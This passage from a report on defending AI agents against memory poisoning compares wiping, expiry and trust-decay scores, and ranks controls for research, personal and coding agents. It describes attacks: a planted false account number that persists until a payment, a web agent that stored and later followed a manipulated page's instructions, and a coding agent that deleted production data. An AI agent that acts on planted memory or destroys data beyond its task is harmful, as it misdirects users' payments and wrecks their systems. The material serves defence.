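The identity entry recommends wiping an agent's state between tasks, a stricter measure than the memory entry recommends. Wiping would remove the false account number before day 20, but the office assistant would also forget everything else it had learned. The advice makes more sense for an agent whose tasks are unrelated. A personal assistant would have to rely on the memory entry's recommendations to label, expire and check what it keeps.

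How well expiry works depends on the period. Velida suggests deleting old conversations after 90 days, which would leave the day-0 entry in place throughout the office attack. He also sketches a trust score that declines with age, so that after d days

trust = starting trust × e^(−0.01d)

and the harness ignores anything below 0.5. An entry that starts at 1 still has a score of 0.82 on day 20 and doesn't fall below 0.5 until day 70. If entries from outside email started at 0.6, the false number would drop out after 18 days, just before the payment. Genuine facts from email would disappear on the same schedule unless someone verified them. Velida had not built the score into his own agent, and the attacker could send the email again on day 19.

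Another recommendation is to stop an agent's own output from automatically entering trusted memory, which directly addresses summaries that hide where a claim came from. This is probably more useful than scanning new memories for malicious content, because scanners did badly in tests against carefully written attack emails.

OWASP has also released a free tool that implements some of the memory guidance. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026), the tool checks every read and write, and can block or quarantine an entry or restore a snapshot. The article describes a benchmark of 40 hand-curated attack texts. That is a reasonable start, but too small a sample to show how the tool would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

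### Which measures to adopt first

The best measure to start with depends on what the agent can do and how closely people supervise it. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* describes a later OWASP report that groups agents by purpose, including coding and personal agents, and considers autonomy separately for each group. For example, an agent that asks before every payment needs different controls from one that makes payments overnight without approval.

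A read-only research agent has little authority to misuse, but it reads a lot of untrusted text. The most likely harm is a false claim that carries over from one project to the next. The simplest remedy is to give each project a separate memory and delete it when the project ends. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling or purging memory that is no longer needed. If the owner wants to keep findings, each should include a link to its source. Elaborate rollback matters less because the agent can repeat its research.

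A read-only agent that handles private files can still leak them through a web search. Shah and Kathrotia also cite an attack in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the page's instructions, and later recalled them on other websites. The owner should therefore keep confidential projects away from open web research, even if the agent can't edit anything.

A personal assistant relies on memory to be useful, reads messages from strangers and can act for its user. Its owner should first separate what strangers wrote from what the user said, and require approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments to new accounts. The next priorities are narrow access tokens for each kind of task, then checkpoints that go back several months. The user should also be able to read and delete individual memories, because there may be no security team to do it.

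For a coding agent with production access, the priority is to limit what it can destroy. The PocketOS deletion shows why narrow credentials and separate backups should come before any work on its memory. The agent can often do most of its work on a test copy and propose changes for the live system.

Written rules are a weak substitute for these limits. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the instruction files that agents load, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Jarmak makes a similar point about human review. A reviewer can record a rejection while the system can still carry out the change, so the approval has to control whether the command can run.

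Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, while always requiring approval for some actions. A good record of fixing tests is evidence for letting the agent fix more tests unsupervised, but not for letting it change a live database. The same approach suits an agent returning to work after a compromise. The company can first give the agent read access and let it propose changes, and restore production access last.
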